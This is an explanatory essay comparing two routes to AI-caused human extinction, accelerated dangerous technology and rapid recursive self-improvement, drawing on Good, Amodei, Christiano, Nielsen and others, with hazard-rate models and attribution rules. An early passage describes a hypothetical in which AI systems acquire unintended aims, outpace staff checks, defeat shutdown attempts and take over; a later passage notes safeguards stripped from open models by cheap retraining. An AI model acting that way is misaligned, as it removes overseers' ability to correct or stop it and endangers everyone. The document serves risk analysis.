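# AI and human extinction: faster technological progress compared with rapid self-improvement

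## Two accounts of how AI could lead to human extinction

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to human extinction in two broad ways. In the *technology route*, AI could speed up scientific research in general, so that dangerous technologies other than AI itself arrive sooner or spread more widely, and people acquire the means to kill everyone before they have worked out how to guard against them. In the *self-improvement route*, AI could speed up research on AI itself, until AI systems become so capable, so quickly, that they escape human control and cause extinction. Extinction means that nobody survives, so a catastrophe that killed a billion people would fall far short of it.

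In one scenario where faster technological progress could lead to extinction, AI lets biochemists do thirty years of work in three. Some of them make medicines from mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones. One laboratory builds a whole bacterium from mirror-image parts, and it escapes. Nothing in nature can digest it, so it spreads until it has crowded out the living things that people depend on. Every AI system in this scenario did what its users asked. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the danger as real in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He cites a 2024 scientific report that put mirror bacteria one to a few decades away, and he thinks an AI far more capable than today's might work out how to make them much sooner. He concedes that scientists are very unsure how soon anyone could build such an organism and what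 it would do.

In the self-improvement account, an AI company lets its best model run the research programme, and the model designs a better one in six months. That model designs its own successor in two months, and soon the staff can no longer follow or check the work. One of the models picks up an aim that nobody intended and trains it into its successors. By the time anyone notices, the systems run enough of the world's machinery to defeat every attempt to switch them off. They divert the land and energy that people need to survive to other uses, and humans die out.

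The two stories call for different precautions, so a single estimate of "extinction from AI" that combined them would be of little use. In the mirror-life story, a bacterium does the killing. The danger begins when chemists become able to build it and lasts for as long as they can, possibly for centuries. A ban on building it would help, but a treaty on mirror bacteria would not stop the AI systems that escaped in the company story. In that story, AI systems do the killing, and the danger is greatest over the months or years in which AI takes over AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests precautions for that period, including careful monitoring, a limit on how much capability may rise per month, and enforced pauses at chosen levels. Monitoring an AI for disobedience would not stop a chemist whose AI obeys.

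The two routes are connected, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* presents them as parts of one process. AI that automates AI research produces more capable AI workers for the rest of the economy, including its laboratories, and powerful new weapons may then arrive before robust protections against them. A self-improving AI could therefore add to the risk from faster technological progress even if people kept it firmly under control.

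### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The self-improvement account goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some references date to 1965 and others to 1966, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

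The extinction risk depends entirely on whether that proviso holds, but Good emphasized the need for such a machine. His opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He seems to have changed his mind late in life. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, reported that in an unpublished autobiographical statement of 1998, Good suspected such a machine would lead to the extinction of man.

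The argument also has a gap. Even if a better designer can make a better machine, that does not determine how much better the machine will be, how long the work will take, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find than the last. If each machine gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Whether the machines' abilities grow rapidly or level off depends on growth equations that the passage does not include.

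*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing part or all of the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of it. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress in AI keeps accelerating for a time. Ord argues that the danger comes largely from AI capabilities advancing faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. A single AI with the wrong aims could also corrupt every AI after it, as in the story above.

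Vernor Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had captured the essence of runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named physical extinction as one possible result but doubted that it was the scariest.

Vinge also briefly distinguished the two routes. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress accelerating towards a point after which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge took von Neumann to mean normal progress, without superhuman intellect, and thought that this alone would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The technology route starts from much the same picture, but its proponents are more worried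 about which technologies that progress might produce.

### The technology account and Amodei's five categories

*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a simple form of the argument. The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI endangers humanity because it will markedly speed up their development and widen access to them. AI Impacts records the obvious reply that if AI supplies general cognitive labour, it should also speed up the work that protects people.

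The argument therefore needs some reason why protection would lag. One possible reason is that AI could replace the many people large projects have always needed. Most people will not work on a project to destroy humanity, so the few who would like to have lacked workers. AI Impacts notes that this reasoning shows there is an effect but not how large it is. A second possible reason is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some discovery might give small groups enormous destructive power without giving anyone else a defence. A third is that new weapons may take people by surprise. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* cites nuclear weapons as the precedent, because physicists first theorised them only twelve years before the bombs existed.

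Amodei's essay is good evidence that people close to the technology now hold this view, and it shows how the two routes relate to other worries. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027. All of them would be much more capable than any Nobel laureate, and they could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He then lists five things a national security adviser should fear.

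*Autonomy risks* are the danger that the AI itself turns hostile, and they include the self-improvement route. Amodei argues that training is unpredictable, that some of the odd behaviour it produces will be coherent and persistent, and that some of that behaviour will be destructive. He thinks this is easier to defend than the stronger claim that training must produce AI that seeks power, which he rejects. He also expects the feedback loop to matter, and wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. But the risk he describes does not depend on the loop, because a model that people had trained in the ordinary way could go wrong for the same reasons. His autonomy category is therefore wider than the self-improvement route.

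In *misuse for destruction*, the AI obeys people who use it to cause destruction. This risk falls under the technology route. Amodei argues that anyone able to release a plague today is probably highly trained and disciplined, with a career to lose, and so is unlikely to want to. AI could give the same ability to people who do want to. He worries most about biology, because disease agents spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people. Most of the attacks he has in mind would kill millions but fall far short of extinction. The exception is mirror life, which could end all life.

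In *misuse for seizing power*, governments and companies use autonomous drones, mass surveillance and propaganda to take control. Amodei thinks this probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse by individuals and small groups. He fears a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, which would be an *existential catastrophe*, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People would still be alive, so it counts towards neither route. However, he doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with such AI, and if AI research hastened the development of weapons that led to a war with no survivors, those deaths would count towards the technology route. *Economic disruption*, meaning mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, counts towards neither.

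The remaining category, *indirect effects*, should be central to the technology route, judging by its description. Amodei calls it a catchall for unknown unknowns, particularly things that go wrong because AI has accelerated science and technology in general. He gives three examples. Rapid advances in biology might greatly lengthen lives or raise human intelligence, and go badly if, say, the enhanced people became less stable or hungrier for power. AI might change everyday life in unhealthy ways, through addiction to AI companions or new religions that AI invents. People might also lose their sense of purpose. None of these examples involves extinction. The technology route's lethal cases are in the misuse category, so a reader who looked only under "indirect effects" would wrongly conclude that this route causes few deaths. The amount of space each category gets doesn't indicate its share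 of the risk, since Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

### Hazard rates and horizons

Any estimate of the probability of extinction by either route needs a date. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a disaster happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The *cumulative probability* is the chance that it has happened by some date, called the *horizon*.

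Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through any one year is then 0.999, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. The cumulative probability over ten years is what remains, about 1%. Over a hundred years it is 9.5%. Over a thousand, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so the cumulative probability is about 63%. (Simply adding up 0.1% a thousand times would give 100%, which is wrong because humanity can die out only once, and the later years pose a risk only if people reach them.)

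A risk that looks negligible over a decade can be more likely than not over a millennium. Real hazard rates also change over time. If the danger from self-improving AI is high for a few years and then nearly vanishes, because people have either lost control of the AI or secured control, its cumulative probability rises quickly and then levels off. If new technologies pose a small but steady danger, the cumulative probability keeps rising. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every hazard rate and still disagree about which route is more likely to lead to extinction, if one is considering the period to 2040 and the other the period to 3000.

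### Year-equivalents

Calendar time is an awkward measure of progress when AI changes how much happens in a year. A *year-equivalent* is the amount of technological progress that one year brought before AI sped up research. The *speed-up factor* is the number of year-equivalents per calendar year. Amodei expects "a century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade", which is 100 year-equivalents in ten calendar years, or a speed-up factor of ten.

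Calendar years and year-equivalents of progress are measured separately because AI can speed up research without speeding up everything else. If mirror bacteria are thirty year-equivalents away, a speed-up factor of ten brings them within reach in three calendar years, but a legislature that needs four years to pass a law on them still needs four years. Much of the case for the technology route depends on mismatches like this one. The case would be much weaker if defences sped up just as fast, since dangerous inventions would come sooner but people would be equally well prepared for them. The speed-up factor can also differ between fields. A figure for AI research can't be assumed to apply to virology, where cells still take just as long to grow.

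As of November 2026, AI systems are strong and still improving fast at tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially coding and mathematics, but are much weaker at work that takes judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give the latest results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and report that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Yet when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical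 arguments. An earlier METR study, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He reports that AI manages much shorter tasks on the messy work those companies do, and that at OpenAI the length of task it handles reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

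## Deciding which deaths count for which route

Estimating how the risk divides between the routes depends on first choosing which outcome the probability refers to and what makes a disaster count as caused by AI. People who quote figures in public rarely state either choice, and both can change which route looks more dangerous.

### Choosing the outcome

Most published estimates concern one of four outcomes. Extinction is the narrowest. "Most people die" usually means that more than half do, which could still leave billions of survivors. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. Existential catastrophe is the widest outcome and includes nearly every takeover.

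Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI under control, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he describes a takeover as a world where AI systems are in charge, as humans are today, and where a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the Earth became uninhabitable, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if everybody lived.

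News coverage tends not to separate these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure could include the worldwide dictatorship he fears, in which people survive, so he might well think extinction less likely than Hubinger does, despite giving a larger number.

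This comparison is about extinction, but figures for extinction are scarcer than figures for takeover or mass death. An estimator therefore often has to start from a figure for takeover or mass death and convert it. Each route needs its own conversion estimate, because there is no reason to expect wars and takeovers to leave survivors equally often. For the self-improvement route, that estimate is the chance of extinction given a takeover.

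### Choosing the rule of attribution

Suppose terrorists release a virus that an AI system helped them design, and nobody survives. Under an immediate-cause rule, the deaths count towards biological disaster rather than AI. Under a counterfactual rule, they count towards AI if the disaster would not have happened without AI, for example because the terrorists could never have designed the virus by themselves.

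The immediate-cause rule is easier to apply, but it can assign deaths to the wrong route if "cause" means the weapon. People might release a virus, or an AI that had escaped control might release the same virus to get people out of its way. The deaths would be medically identical but belong to different routes. It makes more sense to classify the deaths by whose actions led to them, attributing them to people in the first case and to the AI in the second.

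The counterfactual rule needs a time horizon. Suppose people would have built the virus in 2070 anyway, and AI brings it forward to 2040. With a horizon of 2050, AI is responsible for the extinction, but with a horizon of 2100, it has only changed the date. The rule also requires two probabilities, while the immediate-cause rule requires one. If the chance of extinction from an engineered disease by 2050 is 8% with AI and 3% without it (both numbers are invented), AI contributes five percentage points. The contribution would be negative if AI helped people develop vaccines more than it helped them develop viruses, but the immediate-cause rule would not show this.

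Counterfactual contributions may also fail to add up to the total. If each route independently has a 10% chance of killing everyone by some date, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Removing either route would lower the risk to 10%, so each contributes nine points, for a sum of 18. The missing point is the 1% chance that both routes would lead to extinction, in which case removing only one would not prevent it. The gap is small here, but with two independent risks of 50%, the total would be 75% and the contributions would add up to only 50 points.

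### AI as a risk factor

AI can also make extinction more likely without killing anyone or inventing anything. Ord calls something an *existential risk factor* if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it doesn't threaten humanity's future directly. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but could push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or fund worse ones.

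Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI well short of human level already has effects of this kind. In one of their causal chains, governments see AI as a contest between technological superpowers. The rivalry makes international cooperation harder, rewards those who skip safety precautions, and creates pressure to build autonomous weapons. An "AI cold war dynamic" could then make actual war more likely, and divert money and attention from other dangers. They borrow a distinction between misuse (someone deliberately does harm with AI), accidents (a fault makes AI behave harmfully), and structural risks (AI harms people by changing the environment in which they act). The arms race is a structural risk because it can cause harm even if nobody misuses an AI system and no system malfunctions.

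Their position paper maps possible causes without assigning them probabilities, and it deliberately sets aside most of AI's benefits. It is therefore decent evidence that such pathways exist, but it doesn't support any claim about the size of the net effect.

Some of these pathways fall outside both routes. If rivalry over AI led to a war with no survivors, fought with nuclear weapons that already exist, faster research would have played no part. An estimate of AI's total effect on extinction should include that war on a separate line, because counting it under the technology route would exaggerate the danger of faster research.

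### A table of four cases

Most of the remaining cases can be settled by asking whether AI improved itself quickly or gradually before the disaster, and whether an AI acting on its own goals or people using a new technology caused it. Disasters caused by people include accidents, such as bacteria escaping from a laboratory.

| | An AI acting on its own goals | People using a new technology |
|---|---|---|
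| **Fast self-improvement** | An AI company's models outrun its staff, escape control and cause extinction. *Self-improvement route.* | An intelligence explosion hands people new weapons, and they use them. *Mixed: technology route.* |
| **Gradual self-improvement** | Over decades, people hand AI so much control that they cannot take it back, and they die out. *Mixed: neither route.* | AI speeds up biochemistry, and mirror bacteria escape. *Technology route.* |

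In the top-right case, a government might let its AI improve itself for eight months while keeping it obedient. The government then asks the AI for weapons that no enemy could survive, a rival government does the same, and they go to war. The AI systems obeyed their users, and the weapons came early because AI sped up research, so the deaths count towards the technology route. But a limit on how quickly AI may improve, of the sort Ord suggests, could have prevented them. Someone who classifies risks by remedy could reasonably move this cell to the self-improvement route, as long as they also removed it from the technology route.

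The bottom-left case, a loss of control with no intelligence explosion, is too slow for the self-improvement route and isn't a case of people misusing a technology. It needs its own line, because leaving it out would make AI look safer than it is, especially to anyone who doubts that rapid self-improvement will happen.

A survey of views could easily miss worries about gradual change like those of Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard. Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* presents him as relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence, partly because he suspects the ceiling on intelligence isn't very high. Yet he supports pausing AI. His main scenario is gradual disempowerment, in which a handful of companies wield very powerful AI over an enfeebled public. That scenario doesn't fit neatly in the bottom-left cell either,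 because the companies are made up of people and nobody has to die.

Where to draw the line between the rows is partly a matter of choice. A natural place to draw it is at a *fast takeoff*, a move from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to about a year. Allowing five years instead would move some takeovers from the bottom row to the top, which would raise the estimate for the self-improvement route even though the forecast of events had not changed.

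### Christiano's 2023 figures

In a 2023 podcast interview, Christiano gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and also spoke of "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the larger number in its headline. After seeing people misread these numbers, Christiano wrote out a fuller set of guesses. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them with diagrams of how they overlap. The guesses are still useful because he gave separate figures for different outcomes and causes.

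He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of that, 15 points were for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and seven were for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for nine. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. That is the sum of 22 points for takeover, nine for mass death from other causes, and 15 for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

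| Outcome | With takeover | Without takeover | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% | 55% |
| Future irreversibly damaged | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |

Takeover therefore accounts for 55% of the deaths and 48% of the wider damage. The difference between these shares is not reliable, because Christiano called his numbers best guesses with no model behind them. He said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and that his percentages should be treated as having half a significant figure. He thought only the 15% for AI systems that humans build was much related to his job, and he recommended against deferring to any of the numbers.

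The 55% can also include disasters that leave survivors, because by "most humans" he meant more than half. Takeover's share of extinction risk could therefore be higher or lower, and either would be consistent with what he wrote. If every deadly takeover killed everyone but only a third of the other disasters did, takeover would account for 11 percentage points of extinction risk and the other disasters for three, so takeover's share would be 79%. If only half of the deadly takeovers killed everyone but all of the other disasters did, takeover would account for 5.5 points and the other disasters for nine, so its share would be 38%.

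The columns don't match the two routes either, because a takeover is an outcome and a fast takeoff is only one way to reach it. In the 2023 interview, Christiano contrasted his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who expects an "extremely fast transformation" once AI arrives. Christiano expected change to accelerate more gradually but still took takeover seriously. His 22% therefore includes slow takeovers, which fall in the bottom-left cell of the table of cases. The seven points for AI built by AI may also include slow takeovers, because he specified only who built the AI, and a takeover by a later generation could take years to develop.

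The nine points also only roughly match the technology route, because they would include a nuclear war during a period of rapid change even if AI had contributed nothing to the weapons.

### Dying now and dying later

Christiano also separated dying now from dying later. He thought there was a good chance that AI would not kill people itself, but that AI and other technologies would speed up the world so much that something else killed them shortly afterwards. He would not call that dying "from AI", but he said it would still happen soon in calendar time and doubted the distinction would comfort most people.

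In effect he was applying the immediate-cause rule and pointing out what it omits. Suppose the world was heading for a disastrous war a hundred year-equivalents from now, and AI compresses them into ten calendar years. An immediate-cause rule attributes the deaths to the war, while a counterfactual rule with a horizon of 2050 attributes them to AI, because without AI the war would have come in the next century. If AI brings the war forward, people alive today lose decades of life they would otherwise have had, so for them the earlier date is most of the harm. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity lasts for thousands of years, the earlier date matters much less, unless the slower world would have used the extra ninety years to avoid the war.

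### Christiano's updates in 2026

Christiano has since published new figures for takeover, over much shorter periods. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk rises from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in the second and third, since the probability of avoiding loss of control is 96% for the first year and 85% for all three.

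He tied this risk to rapid acceleration. He wrote that once AI has fully automated AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. His 2026 figures therefore fit the self-improvement route much better than his 22% did, but they are still for loss of control. He wrote that "most people could die" after such a loss.

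In November 2026, Paul Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This may be less of a jump from 4% than it sounds, because the midpoint between 1% and 10% in ratio terms is about 3%, so 4% was already closer to 10%. However, he also said that the previous two months had brought large updates about how quickly things could go, including the performance of AI on research tasks in mathematics and computer science (quoted in thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

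In the lectures he also described takeover as something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the real probability to be lower because people will take some precautions. In 2023 he had given roughly 50% for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. The coin-flip figure is much higher than the 22% mostly because the two assume different conditions.

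All of these figures are for takeover or loss of control. They don't update the split between 11 points of death from takeover and nine from other causes, so that split is still a guess from 2023. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" for AI misalignment disrupting a listener's normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. That figure doesn't update the split either. It equals his 2023 figure for most humans dying, but it covers a wider outcome and a different period.

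### Mismatched outcomes and double counting

Writers on takeover often give the chance of losing control, while writers on weapons more often count deaths, so it is easy to compare one route's disempowerment figure with the other's extinction figure by mistake. This can change the result a lot. In Christiano's estimates, takeover is 71% of the risk if we compare his 22% for takeover with his 9% for deaths from other causes. It is only 31% if we compare his 11% for deaths from takeover with his 24% for all damage without takeover. Christiano made all of these guesses at the same time, and takeover's share is about half when we compare like with like.

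Double counting mostly happens in the mixed cells. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 4% in the top-left cell, 3% in the top right, 2% in the bottom left and 5% in the bottom right. If each extinction goes in only one cell, the total is 14%. One specialist estimates the risk from intelligence explosions at 7% (the top row), and another estimates the risk from new technologies at 8% (the right-hand column). Both are correct, but adding them gives 15%. That sum counts the top-right cell, an explosion that gives people weapons, twice and leaves out the bottom-left cell, gradual loss of control. The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the sum looks plausible.

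Keeping the cells separate gives 8% for the technology route, 4% for the self-improvement route, and 2% for gradual loss of control. A government considering a limit on the speed of self-improvement would use the top row instead. The limit could prevent at most 7% of extinction risk, and less if some of the same weapons would arrive a few years later anyway.

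## Modelling the risk from faster technological progress

If mirror bacteria are possible, people would probably have learned to build them eventually even without AI. AI therefore makes extinction by this route more likely only if inventions are more dangerous when they arrive earlier, if AI gives more people access to them, or if it uncovers some that people would never have found. All three are plausible, but faster progress can also make people safer, so a model has to allow for both effects.

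### The catastrophic tools argument

AI Impacts' argument has three premises: some technologies other than AI could endanger humanity, AI will speed up their development, and AI will widen access to them. Examples offered for the first premise include engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). If people can already name a few such technologies, there are probably others that nobody has thought of. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that a technology catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. Answering this objection requires examining particular technologies.

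Models should estimate the speed of technological progress separately from how many people can use the resulting technology. If only four laboratories can make a lethal virus, the danger depends on their staff and security. The danger is far greater if forty thousand people can make it, even if the virus is invented on the same date.

Someone could accept all three premises and still object that AI only changes when humanity faces the risks. In a longer version of the argument, AI Impacts therefore adds the premise that risks to humanity "are more threatening if faced sooner". Most of the disagreement is about this premise. AI Impacts also lists a version in which the spread of very powerful technologies makes a catastrophic accident more likely.

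As it stands, the argument seems to count against anything that speeds up research, including universities and microscopes. AI Impacts makes a milder objection: many technologies contribute to faster progress, and it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others. Singling out AI requires showing that speeding research up tenfold does some harm that speeding it up by a fifth does not. It can, if defences have enough spare capacity to absorb a small acceleration but not a large one.

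### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first premise its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and cooperating across borders.

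Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. A weapon could become so destructive and so easy to make that a few malicious people could devastate the world with it. Powerful states could gain the means to devastate the world and a strong incentive to use them, for instance because whoever struck first would win. Millions of people could each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, with ruinous combined effects. An experiment could carry a danger that nobody recognised until it was too late. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense even if no technology could cause extinction.

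Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives a real example of a hidden danger on a smaller scale. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb produced a blast of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether such a bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life, and had concluded that it would not. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

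Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worries most about a stricter version of Bostrom's hypothesis. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.) Bostrom's hypothesis, as Nielsen acknowledges, also covers expensive and difficult technologies. Nielsen thinks superintelligent AI would very likely find recipes for ruin. But an acquaintance he respects enormously thought a vulnerable world extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither of them could prove his case. Any probability for the first premise therefore rests partly on intuition and should have a wide range.

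Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer the common feeling that nothing cheap and easy could do so much damage. One person can start a fire for free, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost about $55 billion to fire. The example is good evidence that a small cause can have a large effect and that defence can cost several times as much as the damage, but it is no evidence that anything so small could kill everyone.

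Inventing a technology is also different from using it, as AI Impacts points out. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nielsen finds this impressive but not very reassuring, because on at least two occasions a single person's decision stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. Some groups also want an apocalypse. When Japanese police raided the cult Aum Shinrikyo, they found enough sarin nerve gas to kill over four million people, by one historian's account. The cult's attacks had limited success, and Nielsen worries in part that AI will give such groups the competence they lack.

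The probability of extinction from a technology is the probability that someone invents it, multiplied by the probability that someone then uses or releases it before a defence exists, multiplied by the probability that nobody survives. This product could be much smaller than the probability of invention alone.

### Why aligned AI might not be enough

*Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and to refuse requests that society considers too dangerous. Nielsen argues that alignment would not eliminate the risk from faster technological progress, even though an aligned AI could refuse to design the virus.

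His first reason is that knowledge that helps people can also be used to harm them. Gene therapy needs viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system. A model that could design those would be just as useful to someone designing a weapon. Nielsen doubts that developers can keep safe and dangerous knowledge apart for long, because researchers study how biology works, which doesn't change, while the line between safe and dangerous depends on a social consensus that does.

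Safeguards are also easy to strip from a model that anyone can download. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. As a precaution, the Arc Institute left all viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, and the model is extremely bad at generating human viruses as a result. But its developers released it openly and warned that further training might undo the precaution, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could do this quickly. The evidence is weaker for models that a company keeps on its own servers, where outsiders can't retrain them freely, but Nielsen argues that armed forces, rival companies and idealists would build unrestricted versions of their own.

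Nielsen also argues that much alignment research makes the danger worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success set off a race to build more capable AI. Nielsen concludes that alignment work at AI companies makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner while doing little to prepare the world for them. He doesn't estimate how much sooner they will arrive, which makes his claim hard to assess.

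Besides training an aligned AI to refuse individual requests, its developers could give it a general principle, such as never developing a technology faster than human institutions can cope with. This is plausible because people have often seen dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before fission was discovered, and many scientists working towards mirror life abandoned the work before anyone had built a mirror bacterium. The lithium mistake shows that experts also miss dangers, but the larger problem is that a refusal restrains only the system that refuses. If one aligned AI became dominant, it could also stop everybody else from building the technology. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has pressed Nielsen on this case, in which alignment would plainly be the main goal. Nielsen replies that alignment is still a means to safety, and that companies will fund plenty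 of it anyway. Alignment would therefore reduce the risk from the technology route a lot if there were one dominant AI, but much less if many groups had comparable systems.

Nielsen also treats an AI that escapes control as one more recipe for ruin, which makes the self-improvement route a special case of the vulnerable world. Anyone who adopts his classification has to avoid counting that route twice. The fit isn't perfect. He concedes that the first superintelligence would probably be extremely expensive, and an AI that already ran enough robots and infrastructure might not need any new technology to kill everyone.

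### Danger per year and danger per step

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk*, which is danger per year, from *transition risk*, which is danger per step of progress. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because every year they exist carries some chance of a nuclear war, so the total danger depends on how many years they exist. An experiment that might go wrong creates transition risk. If it has the same chance of disaster whenever it takes place, doing it earlier changes only when the disaster might happen.

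If a stretch of progress takes ten years at ordinary speed and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 1%. At double speed, the same progress takes five years, and the total risk depends on how the hazard rate changes.

| Hazard rate at double speed | Example | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.1% a year) | Nuclear arsenals that already exist | About 0.5% |
| Doubled (0.2% a year) | Experiments that each carry a fixed risk | About 1% |
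| Quadrupled (0.4% a year) | Experiments that also become riskier because inspectors have half as long for each | About 2% |

Faster progress is therefore safer if the hazard rises less than in proportion to speed, neutral if it rises exactly in proportion, and more dangerous if it rises more than that.

Recent work on how fast companies should develop AI itself uses the same distinction. In the model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slower research increases state risk because it means more months at each level of capability, while the risk from each step depends only on how far capability advances. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause in such a model stops the risk from new steps, while the risk from existing systems continues but falls as safety researchers learn more. Without any safety research, the hazard rate would be the same at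 the end of the pause as at the beginning.

Slower development allows time for more than safety research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) lists new institutions, legal rules and technical fixes such as vaccines, along with the chance to learn how dangerous the technology is before using it on a large scale.

### What "Existential Risk and Growth" derives

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and that technology passes through every level in turn. The total danger is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time people spend there, added up over all levels:

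cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The chance of survival is e^(−cumulative hazard). Because speed is in the denominator, doubling it over a dangerous range of technology levels halves the cumulative hazard from that range.

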